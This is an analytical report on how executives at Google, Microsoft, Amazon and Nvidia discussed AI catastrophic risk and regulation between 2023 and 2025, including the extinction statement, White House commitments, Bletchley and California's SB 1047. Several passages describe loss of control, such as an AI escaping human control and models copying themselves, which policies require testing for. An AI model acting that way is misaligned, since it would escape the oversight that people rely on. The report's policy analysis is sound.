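# How Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia leaders changed the way they talk about AI risk, 2023 to 2025

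## The four companies, their leaders and the risks in question

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are American technology companies whose models, data centers and chips run much of the world's artificial intelligence. In May 2023 senior people at Google and Microsoft signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and that year their companies asked governments for rules on AI. By 2025 the same companies spoke mainly about the danger of adopting AI too slowly, American leadership and competition with China. The change could have come from new evidence, commercial interest, the second Trump administration, rivalry with China, or some combination of these.

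The size of the change is also uncertain. The journalist Lovely noted in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* that the heads of the three leading AI laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have all said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction. Most chief executives of the much larger companies that own, fund or supply those laboratories never used such language, so they had less to retreat from.

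### What each company does and stands to gain

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Google puts its Gemini models into its search engine, phone software and office programs, and sells access to them through its cloud business. It also designs its own AI chips. Most of its revenue still comes from advertising beside search results, and chatbots that answer questions directly can take traffic away from search.

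Microsoft entered frontier AI through OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in which it first invested in 2019. According to Mint's *Microsoft is on a new AI journey after reworked OpenAI deal* (2026), their original agreement made Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, OpenAI's only cloud provider, and Microsoft promised not to compete in building superintelligence, a machine better than any person at knowledge work. The two companies loosened those terms in October 2025. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* reports that Microsoft then held a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, after investing some $13.8 billion, and that OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services. A second deal, in April 2026, let OpenAI sell through any cloud. Microsoft now also trains its own models, though the head of that effort described some of them as "mid-class".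 It still depends heavily on OpenAI. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported an analysis of company filings that traced about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI.

Under the old contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI's board declared that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that matches the human brain). Lovely infers that OpenAI had a strong incentive to declare AGI early. Microsoft had the opposite incentive. So when either company's chief executive said between 2023 and mid-2025 that AGI was close, or that it would matter less than people expected, his remarks also had implications for the contract.

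Amazon rents out computing power through Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud business that brings in most of its profit. AWS sales rose 39% in a year to $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Amazon Q3 operating income jumps 61% to $28.1 billion* (2026). Its Bedrock service sells access to competing AI models, and Amazon's chief executive told investors that six to eight models might soon each handle at least 95% of workloads, according to Millward's *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (2026). If he is right, Amazon earns money whichever laboratory's models customers choose. Amazon has nonetheless backed one laboratory in particular, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Israeli business paper Globes, in *דוחות אמזון מאכזבים; המניה נופלת במסחר המאוחר* (2026), valued Amazon's stake in Anthropic at about $190 billion at the end of June 2026. Anthropic has promised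 to buy at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon. In one quarter of 2026 Amazon booked a pre-tax gain of about $53 billion, mostly because Anthropic had become more valuable.

Nvidia sells the chips that most AI developers use to train and run their models. Its revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026 was $115.8 billion, about twice that of a year earlier. Data centers supplied roughly 93% of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). More than half of the data-center sales, $60.1 billion, went to the largest cloud operators, a group that includes Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Nvidia is therefore the most exposed of the four companies to anything that slows AI development, and to export controls, the US rules on which countries may buy advanced AI chips.

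Regulation threatens some of these companies more than others. A license requirement for frontier models might benefit a company that already has such a model and the lawyers to keep the license. It could only hurt Nvidia, which profits from each new developer that enters the market.

### The speakers

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, addresses investors and heads of government. Demis Hassabis co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and still runs it. James Manyika was senior vice president for research, technology and society in 2023. Kent Walker, a lawyer, is president of global affairs and argues Google's case to governments.

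Satya Nadella is chief executive of Microsoft. Brad Smith, its president and vice chair, is also a lawyer and has for years been its main spokesman on regulation. Kevin Scott was chief technology officer and Eric Horvitz chief scientific officer when the extinction statement appeared. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, led a startup called Inflection AI in 2023 and became chief executive of Microsoft AI in 2024. Suleyman and Hassabis were worried about AI before the current boom. According to *Genius Makers*, Cade Metz's history of the field, which Lovely excerpts, DeepMind's founders refused to sell their laboratory unless the buyer guaranteed an independent ethics board, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook balked at the condition.

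Amazon's speakers are Andy Jassy, the chief executive since 2021; Jeff Bezos, the founder and executive chair; and David Zapolsky, the chief legal and global affairs officer. Nvidia's main speaker is Jensen Huang, its co-founder, who ran the company for 33 years until it announced his resignation on 12 November 2026. Colette Kress, the finance chief, is interim chief executive. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, leads a research group that had more than 300 people in 2023, according to Nvidia.

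Five of these fifteen people, Hassabis, Manyika, Scott, Horvitz and Suleyman, signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which was about the risk of extinction from AI. All five were running laboratories or technical departments at the time. Most of what the public heard in 2025 came from the lawyers and the four chief executives, whose job is to speak for a whole company to customers, shareholders and governments.

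### Catastrophic risk, misuse risk and loss of control

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, with extinction as the extreme case. The term covers any harm on this scale, however AI comes to cause it. At Harvard in November 2023, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave the example of an AI system that has direct access to weapons and could decide on its own to launch a war.

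Misuse risk is the risk that people will deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example by making weapons or attacking networks. In a November 2026 interview, recorded in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Smith gave the current example of AI making it much easier to find flaws in software. A company can use that knowledge to repair its code, and a bad actor can use it to break in. Most misuse is far from catastrophic, such as a fraudster cloning a voice to empty one bank account.

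Loss of control is harm done by AI systems that act against the intentions of the people who run them. Lovely reprints a scene from a *New Yorker* profile in which Huang described this risk to an audience of architects in 2023. In his scenario, an AI somehow jumps out of the computer, learns by itself and starts "pressing buttons of all kinds". He said no AI should learn without a human in the loop.

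Speakers often combine different AI risks, such as misuse and loss of control, that call for different responses. If the danger is misuse, it may be enough to control who gets access to a model and what it will help them with. If the danger is loss of control, it doesn't matter who has access, and the debate is about whether anyone should build the system and how they would test it. Schmidt has stressed misuse over the chance that humanity loses control of a powerful AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, combined the risks in October 2023, when he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization at 10 to 25%. His figure is not a probability of extinction, because it covers faults in the model itself, misuse by people or states, conflict that AI might provoke, and society's failure to cope.

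### What a statement proves about its speaker

Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety kept its 2023 statement short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it. Signing such a short text, written by someone else, is good evidence that a person was willing to rank extinction from AI among the world's serious risks, but not of how probable they thought it was or what they wanted done. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the signatories set no specific goal beyond discussion.

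Some observers doubted that the signatures showed even that much. The Los Angeles Times (2023) quoted the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who speculated that the campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. He compared it to social media companies asking for rules so that they could have a say in writing them. That suspicion is more plausible for executives than for Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two academics at the head of the list, who had no AI product to sell. Their signatures show that people could sign for reasons other than marketing, but not that the executives did.

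A signature also stays on record even if the signer's position later changes. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025), a review of how company leaders talk about extreme risk, listed Hassabis's 2023 signature. Close to that entry, it linked to a news report of Pichai's February 2025 remark that the biggest risk of AI could be missing out.

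Staff and lawyers help write a prepared speech, and the speaker chooses it for a specific audience. It is excellent evidence of what the company wanted those listeners to hear, but a poor guide to what the speaker privately believes. What a speaker leaves out can be informative, but only when compared with an earlier speech to a similar audience.

Regulatory filings are the reports that companies must give to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They are reliable about money because US law punishes companies that mislead investors in them, and the chief executive and finance chief must personally certify the annual and quarterly reports. They are much less useful about AI danger because companies use them to list risks to their own business, such as lawsuits and loss of reputation. Lawyers also have good reason to include remote dangers that no executive worries about, since a company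 that has warned its shareholders is harder to sue.

Sworn testimony is the kind of statement the law ties most closely to what the speaker believes. In the United States, a witness commits perjury by willfully stating something material that he does not believe to be true, but he can still leave things out. In January 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an interviewer that the worst case was "lights out for all of us." When senators asked him a similar question under oath that May, he did not mention extinction, as Lovely observes. Both answers may have been sincere, but a historian who had only the testimony would know less about what Altman feared.

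Leaders' frankest remarks often come in interviews, because their answers are less rehearsed and the interviewer can press them. But those answers also depend heavily on the question and the editing. In April 2023, Pichai told CBS that the downside of AI was that humanity at some point loses control of it. The reporter's voice-over narrowed "control" to disinformation and fake images, so viewers could not tell whether Pichai meant that or a broader loss of control.

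Across all five kinds, a remark is more credible when it could hurt the speaker's standing with the audience. A chief executive who tells his own shareholders that his main product could kill people deserves more credence than Jassy does when he tells Amazon's shareholders that AI is a great opportunity, a remark that carries no such risk for him.

### Belief, emphasis and policy demand

Belief is what a leader thinks is true about the danger, such as how likely a catastrophe is. Emphasis is the share of his public talk that he gives to danger rather than benefit. A policy demand is what he asks a government to do or not do. Any of these can change without the others, and much of the argument about the four companies goes wrong by treating all three as one thing.

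Amodei is an example of how a leader's emphasis can change without a new estimate of the risk. In November 2024, thirteen months after he put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25%, an interviewer asked for his current figure. He said that he had never liked the phrase, that companies should measure risks as they came up, and that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". Lovely, who considers Amodei the most worried of the executives he surveyed apart from Elon Musk, takes the exchange as a shift in public emphasis. That reading seems fair, since Amodei gave no new estimate. Two framings recur in 2025. The missed-opportunity framing presents slow adoption as the main danger, and the competitiveness framing presents AI policy mainly as a question of national economic and strategic advantage. An executive can adopt either one without changing his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

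Hinton signed the extinction statement but had refused to sign an open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in AI development. His reason was that if people in America stopped, "people in China wouldn't" (Fortune quoted the remark in its report on the statement). In the spring of 2023, then, he feared the technology without backing that call for a pause, and he was making the argument about China well before the companies adopted it.

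Demands for regulation also vary with the audience and the rule proposed. In May 2023 Altman urged Congress to regulate AI. That same month he told developers that regulating existing models would be a big mistake and that he wanted rules for future ones, according to a blog post by the software company Humanloop that was later removed at OpenAI's request. By November he was saying publicly that even the next couple of generations of models probably needed no heavy regulation. These positions are consistent, as Lovely points out, but a senator and a developer could have come away with opposite impressions. Microsoft had been influential in lobbying to keep general-purpose models out of the European Union's AI Act, according to an investigation from that November that Lovely cites.

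Leaders can also return to stronger demands for regulation. In October 2026 Smith complained that AI faced fewer safety rules than milk and called for global regulation with an emergency brake for developers, as Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*. This suggests that Microsoft's softer tone in 2025 did not mean its president had stopped believing in the danger.

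### Events from May 2023 to July 2025

Neither Donald Trump's return to office nor DeepSeek's success can explain Altman's softer remarks, which date from November 2023. Trump won his second term a year later, and DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model alarmed investors in American AI, released that model only in January 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
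| 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and four other companies make voluntary commitments to the White House, safety promises without legal force |
| 12 September 2023 | Nvidia joins the voluntary commitments on the day that Smith and Dally testify to a Senate subcommittee |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order that requires developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests |
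| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments, including those of the United States and China, sign a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in England |
| 21 May 2024 | Amazon, Google and Microsoft join other developers in new safety commitments at a summit in Seoul |
| Late August 2024 | California's legislature passes SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier models |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
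| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins a second term |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office and revokes Biden's order |
| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia loses almost $600 billion of market value in a day as investors react to DeepSeek's model |
| 6 February 2025 | The White House asks the public for comments on its planned AI strategy, the AI Action Plan |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Pichai and other executives join heads of government at the AI Action Summit in Paris |
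| 15 March 2025 | The period for comments on the AI Action Plan closes |
| 8 May 2025 | Smith testifies at a Senate hearing on winning the AI race |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, a form of federal preemption (a national measure that overrides state law) |
| 23 July 2025 | The Trump administration publishes the AI Action Plan |

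## What the executives said in 2023, from the extinction statement to Bletchley

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement whose signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". Judging whether the four companies later retreated requires knowing which of their people signed it and what the rest were telling the public and governments that year.

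### Who signed

Far more people signed the statement from Google than from Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia. The Center for AI Safety lists Hassabis and two other Google DeepMind leaders as signatories, co-founder and chief AGI scientist Shane Legg and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim. Manyika signed from the parent company, as did three Google vice presidents, Marian Croak, Jay Yagnik and Yossi Matias. Dozens of DeepMind researchers also signed.

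Microsoft's small group of signatories consisted of Scott, Horvitz, a few researchers and a security adviser for Latin America. Bill Gates, who co-founded the company but left its board in 2020, signed under the name of his private office, Gates Ventures. Suleyman signed as chief executive of Inflection AI, so his signature isn't evidence of Microsoft's views.

None of the four chief executives (Pichai, Nadella, Jassy and Huang) signed the statement, and neither did Smith, Walker, Zapolsky, Bezos, Dally or Kress. The trade publication CIO Dive reported at the time that nobody from Amazon had signed, and nobody on the Center's list gives Amazon or Nvidia as an employer. The Center kept adding names after May 2023 and displays the list in installments, so a junior employee of either company may be further down. A prominent executive would very probably be near the top.

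A missing name is weaker evidence of an executive's views than a signature. The signatures are genuine, since the Center for AI Safety confirmed them by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). But the statement spread informally. Roose reported that it went first to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, who had just left Google, and then to the AI laboratories, where some employees signed. It may never have reached Jassy or Huang. That explanation is less convincing for Pichai, because the heads of Google's own AI laboratory signed, as did Manyika, who reported to him. Google evidently let its employees sign, but Pichai did not sign himself.

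Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the letter was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. He had kept it free of policy so that a menu of 30 possible interventions wouldn't dilute the message. This made it easy to sign, and many of those who did had not signed the pause letter of March 2023. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, gave an unfriendly reading of the statement, that it advertised the technology's power without limiting what its makers could do. Nvidia's market value reached a trillion dollars on the day the statement appeared, and Huang had recently been calling AI models "digital engines of the modern economy".

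### What the signers told other audiences

Two signers, Hassabis and Manyika, had sounded less alarmed six weeks before the statement, in a *60 Minutes* report on Google that CBS broadcast on 16 April 2023. The reporter, Scott Pelley, asked Hassabis whether change would come faster than people could adapt. "I don't think so," Hassabis replied, according to CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*. He called humans an infinitely adaptable species and compared AI to the smartphone. Manyika expected AI to change more than two-thirds of jobs and said it did not diminish humanity in any way.

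Neither man said anything on the program that contradicted the statement he later signed. Pelley had asked about adapting to a new technology, and CBS chose which answers to air. Still, viewers had little reason to expect that both men would soon rank the risk from AI with that of nuclear war.

Hassabis became more explicit in the autumn. On 24 October, a week before the British government's summit at Bletchley Park, he told the *Guardian* that the world must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. It had taken too long to coordinate a response to climate change, he said, and "we can't afford the same delay with AI". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) reproduces the remark but wrongly dates it to 2024. Hassabis proposed starting with an international body like the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science.

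In September, less than four months after signing the extinction statement, Suleyman told *MIT Technology Review* that the talk of existential risk had been a "completely bonkers distraction" from practical problems such as privacy, bias and facial recognition. He was still worried about AI, though. In the same period he was promoting *The Coming Wave*, his book about how hard it will be to contain AI and synthetic biology. It would therefore be a mistake to read too much into either his signature or his dismissal.

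### What the chief executives said

Pichai came closest of the four to talking about catastrophe, in the least-watched part of an interview. In the main *60 Minutes* broadcast, he said society was in one sense unprepared because institutions adapt more slowly than the technology moves. He was also optimistic because more people had started worrying early about AI than about any previous technology. His example of harm was fake video, which he said could do a lot of damage "on a societal scale". He wanted regulation of AI in the economy, laws to punish abuse and treaties between countries, and he said the hardest questions about human values were "not for a company to decide".

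The main program did not include Pichai's remark that the downside was humanity losing control of the technology. Lovely found it in the paywalled "Overtime" section, where few people would have seen it. Pichai gave no probability and no date beyond "at some point". CBS News also released a clip, *Google CEO shares his concerns about AI*, in which Pelley asked what kept him up at night. Pichai answered that AI could be very harmful if people deployed it wrongly and that nobody yet had all the answers.

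Two weeks earlier, the hosts of the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* had asked Pichai a blunter question, whether AI could destroy humanity. He replied that there was a "spectrum of possibilities", which neither accepts the idea nor rules it out. Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn* that he would not commit Google to a pause either. Pichai's best-known line, that AI is more profound than fire or electricity, was about how much AI would change. He used it for benefits as readily as for risks and, as Prakash (2023) pointed out in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’*, had been saying it for years, so it is not evidence of alarm.

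Two interviewers asked Nadella nearly the same question about AI risk four months apart. In February 2023, as Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine, a CBS presenter asked him whether "lights out for humanity" was a real concern. Nadella nodded and said, "Runaway AI, if it happens, it's a real problem." He said the way to deal with it was to make sure it never happened. He proposed starting with uses in which people are "unambiguously, unquestionably" in charge, making the models safer and easier to explain, and only then considering other uses.

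In June a *WIRED* interviewer asked Nadella whether he agreed with Altman that superintelligence would come. Nadella said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast", and that it would mean abundance for eight billion people. He said he was haunted by how much later the industrial revolution had reached the parts of the world where he grew up than it had reached the West. Scott and Horvitz had signed the extinction statement a few weeks earlier.

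Nadella could have been sincere both times. In February he accepted that AI would be dangerous if it ran away, and in June he talked as if it would not. But in June he was already saying that the thing to fear was getting the technology late, an early form of the missed-opportunity framing, when Joe Biden was president and few Americans had heard of DeepSeek. A new government and a Chinese rival may explain why that framing became common in 2025, but they don't explain why Nadella was using it in 2023.

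Huang dismissed the danger more thoroughly than anyone else in the group. Over breakfast with Stephen Witt, whose *New Yorker* profile of him appeared in November, he compared a robot's AI to a microwave oven. "I know how it works, so there's nothing there," he said, and he told Witt that he had never worried about the technology. When Witt wondered aloud whether an AI might someday kill someone, Bryan Catanzaro, who leads some of Nvidia's AI research, answered that electricity kills people every year.

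When Huang described his doomsday scenario to the architects, he also told them that machines were two to three years from being able to reason, so he was not assuming slow progress. He apparently thought that keeping a human in the loop solved the problem.

Amazon's leaders said the least. In December 2023, Bezos told the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had signed the extinction statement, that powerful AI tools were "much more likely to help us and save us" than to hurt and destroy us. This allowed some chance of the bad outcome, and was if anything a little less dismissive than his 2018 remark that the idea of an AI overlord that kills everyone was overhyped. Jassy wrote in his April 2023 letter to shareholders that generative AI would be "a big deal for customers, our shareholders, and Amazon", and left any fuller discussion to a later letter.

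Former executives were freer to use strong words. Schmidt, who had left the board of Google's parent company in 2019, called AI an existential risk at a *Wall Street Journal* event in May 2023. He defined that as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed" and said anything able to kill a million people should be regulated. News stories often introduced him as the former head of Google, but he had no authority to speak for the company, so his remarks shouldn't be counted as Google's.

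### What the companies asked governments to do

Microsoft made the boldest request. On 25 May 2023, five days before the extinction statement, it published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, and Smith presented the plan in Washington. Microsoft proposed that a new federal agency license developers of the most capable models. Developers would notify the government before very large training runs, assess each model's dangers and test it before release. Licensed models would run only in licensed data centers, whose operators would have to know who their customers were.

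The blueprint also called for "safety brakes" on AI systems that run critical infrastructure such as power grids and water supplies, so that a person could always slow the system down or switch it off. Smith compared them to the emergency brakes on elevators, school buses and high-speed trains. The brakes were a remedy for loss of control, but he argued for them in ordinary engineering terms. He said that day that his biggest worry was deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, audio and video.

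Smith called for licensing even though he did not publicly predict an imminent catastrophe. At the end of November he told reporters in London that there was no chance of AI more powerful than people within the next twelve months, and that it would take years, if not decades. He still thought the time to work on safety was now.

Google asked for less regulation than Microsoft. Pichai wrote in the *Financial Times* in May that AI was too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well. In June, less than a month after Hassabis and Manyika had ranked AI with nuclear war as a risk, Google opposed the kind of single AI regulator that Microsoft wanted. Responding to a request for comments from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president on communications policy, it proposed that existing agencies, such as those for banking and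 health, each supervise AI in their own field, with technical guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards body.

All four companies accepted voluntary commitments. On 21 July 2023, President Biden hosted seven companies at the White House, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Inflection, which sent Suleyman. They promised to have people inside and outside the company try to make their models misbehave before release (red-teaming). They also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, protect the files that hold a trained model from theft, and develop ways of marking AI-generated content.

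The detailed text went further than most of the executives' speeches. The companies agreed to look for ways a model could lower the barriers to biological, chemical or radiological weapons, to test what it could do in a cyberattack, and to check whether it could copy itself. The last is a test for loss of control, a danger that Amazon agreed to look for although Jassy had not mentioned it to shareholders.

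Most of the commitments covered only future models more powerful than any then on the market, which left out Amazon's Titan and GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. The commitments were also not legally binding, so a company that broke them would face only damage to its reputation.

Five days later Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to research the safety of frontier models and agree on good practice. Only companies that built such models could join. Amazon joined in May 2024, but Nvidia, which mainly sells to the members, did not. In October 2023 the Forum appointed a director, Chris Meserole, and announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research, about a thousandth of what Microsoft alone had by then put into OpenAI.

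### Two testimonies on one day

On 12 September 2023 Smith and Dally testified together before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Its leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, had just published a framework for an AI law under which an independent body would license advanced general-purpose models and AI for high-risk uses. Smith welcomed it as a strong and positive step. He repeated his case for licensing and compared a safety brake to the circuit breaker in every home.

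Dally told the senators that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence was science fiction. He said AI was a software program limited by its training and inputs, and that people would always decide how much power to give it. He accepted that high-risk uses needed oversight, but warned that no country or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development, and that developers abroad could turn to other suppliers if American chips became unavailable.

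That warning served Nvidia's interest in selling chips. It also contained much of what the industry would tell Washington in 2025, that American restrictions would not stop AI but would move the business elsewhere. Dally made the argument under a Democratic president, already with foreign rivals in mind. On the same day, Nvidia joined the voluntary commitments with seven other companies, including IBM, Adobe and Palantir. It promised to test for dangers such as self-copying while its chief scientist told Congress that the worst of them was fiction, though the two positions are compatible if testing is seen as routine care.

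The next day Pichai, Nadella and Huang went to a closed meeting that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had called to discuss AI. Elon Musk told senators that month that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero". Schumer said after the meeting that everyone in the room had raised a hand when he asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI. The raised hands are weak evidence of agreement, because the question did not mention any particular rule. A licensing agency, Google's division of labor among existing agencies and a law against deepfakes would all have counted as a role for government.

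### Bletchley

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Amazon Web Services, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia took part. Hassabis and Manyika came for Google, Smith for Microsoft and Suleyman for Inflection. A few days earlier, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and four other developers had published descriptions of their safety policies at the government's request.

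Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. They wrote that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", but they didn't use the word "extinction". They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they traced the danger to both misuse and loss of control over systems whose aims might not match human intentions.

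Only governments signed the declaration, but some companies joined a separate agreement on the second day, when Sunak met a smaller group without China. Ten developers, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release, especially for dangers to national security and public safety. Nvidia was not part of this agreement, which concerned companies that build frontier models.

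The agreement gave nobody the power to stop a release. Sunak's summary included no threshold for when a model was too dangerous, no rule on how much access a company had to give, and no penalty for refusing. The agreement still changed practice, because until then each company alone had decided who examined its unreleased models. Britain had already announced an AI Safety Institute to do the testing, and the United States announced one during the summit. The governments also asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a report on the state of the science.

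At the Bletchley summit, Suleyman did not rule out a pause in AI development, and thought people would have to consider one very seriously at some point in the next five years or so.

### How much catastrophic-risk language there was to retreat from

The extinction language of 2023 came from people who ran research. For the chief executives, the baseline for later comparison is two short answers to interviewers, Pichai's on losing control and Nadella's on runaway AI. Neither man seems to have raised the subject in a prepared speech, so its absence from a 2025 keynote by either of them is weak evidence of a change. It would be much stronger evidence if Hassabis left it out.

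A reversal would be easier to find in policy, because the companies put their requests in writing. Microsoft had the most to withdraw, since it had proposed requiring a license to train or run the most powerful models. Google had asked for regulation through existing agencies and had promised to test for weapons risks and self-copying. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all made the White House promises, published their safety policies at the British government's request and agreed at Bletchley to government testing of new models. Nvidia had made the White House promises too, but its chief scientist had already told Congress that restrictions would send customers elsewhere.

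## How the companies responded to California's SB 1047 in 2024

In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make the developers of frontier models guard against catastrophes. Several states had already acted on AI, but mostly against misleading or harmful outputs. SB 1047 dealt mainly with how companies develop the models (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The bill would have turned much of what Google, Microsoft and Amazon had promised in 2023 into legal duties.

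### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) would have become the legal developer of the result only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) put the main threshold at roughly ten times the computing behind any existing model, so the bill would not have applied to any model then on the market.

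SB 1047's duties aimed to prevent "critical harm", a term that covered both misuse and loss of control. It included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable gravity counted too. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

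The bill required developers, before they began training a model, to protect it against theft and tampering, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests for critical harm, the safeguards and the conditions for ordering a shutdown. Developers had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety, and show the full version to the state attorney general on request.

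The bill would have required the developer to test, before release, whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It would have barred the developer from releasing the model or using it commercially if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer would also have needed a yearly independent audit from 2026 and an annual statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers.

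Google, Microsoft and Amazon would also have had duties as cloud providers. The bill would have required anyone running a large enough computing cluster to identify customers buying enough computing to train a covered model, ask what they wanted it for, and be able to cut them off. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, fast enough in theory to complete a covered training run in under twelve days.

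The legal standard was reasonable care, and a court could consider whether a company's protocol was worse than those of comparable developers. The attorney general could seek a penalty only if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or imminently threatened public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the training computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the $100 million threshold. Courts could also award damages, which might have come to much more after a catastrophe.

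### How the bill changed before the veto

The version of the bill that reached the Assembly in June exempted developers from most of its duties if they determined, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22", since nobody can test a model that does not exist. The Assembly privacy committee agreed that the exemption made little sense and removed it. The committee also limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, which helped open models, but it added to the companies' obligations by making outside audits compulsory.

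In August Wiener made further concessions. He dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have received developers' safety plans, and removed the penalty of perjury for false statements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance", according to Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*. It kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations.

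Wiener said these changes took account of concerns raised by Anthropic, which had asked the state to punish companies for catastrophes instead of policing them beforehand. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". CalChamber (2024) told Newsom that no amendment could have fixed the bill. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

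### What the four companies said

Google opposed the bill under its own name. In June, Alice Friend, its head of AI and emerging technology policy, wrote to Assembly members and the Newsom administration that the bill would undercut innovation without substantially addressing known risks, according to the newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google telling lawmakers that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment".

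Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that an Assembly analysis listed Google as opposing the bill unless lawmakers amended it. Lawmakers amended it, but Google still did not support it. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Google spokesperson Jenn Crider thanked him, The Verge reported.

Google's objections to SB 1047 follow partly from its opposition in 2023 to a single AI regulator. The bill's proposed Frontier Model Division looked much like the body Google had argued against. But Wiener dropped the division in August, so it cannot have been Google's only objection.

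Microsoft took a milder position. One of its lobbyists said the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law, according to *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024). Microsoft also sent lawmakers a lengthy letter, The Markup reported. The lobbyist's remark to a reporter is weaker evidence than a signed letter would be, but it fits Smith's 2023 request for a federal agency to license frontier models.

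SB 1047's customer checks and shutdown duty resembled measures Microsoft had proposed, but the bill was lighter than Microsoft's proposal in that it required no license. Microsoft still stayed neutral. It may have done so only because it preferred federal regulation, or it may have found a distant federal license easier to support than a state bill that might pass within weeks.

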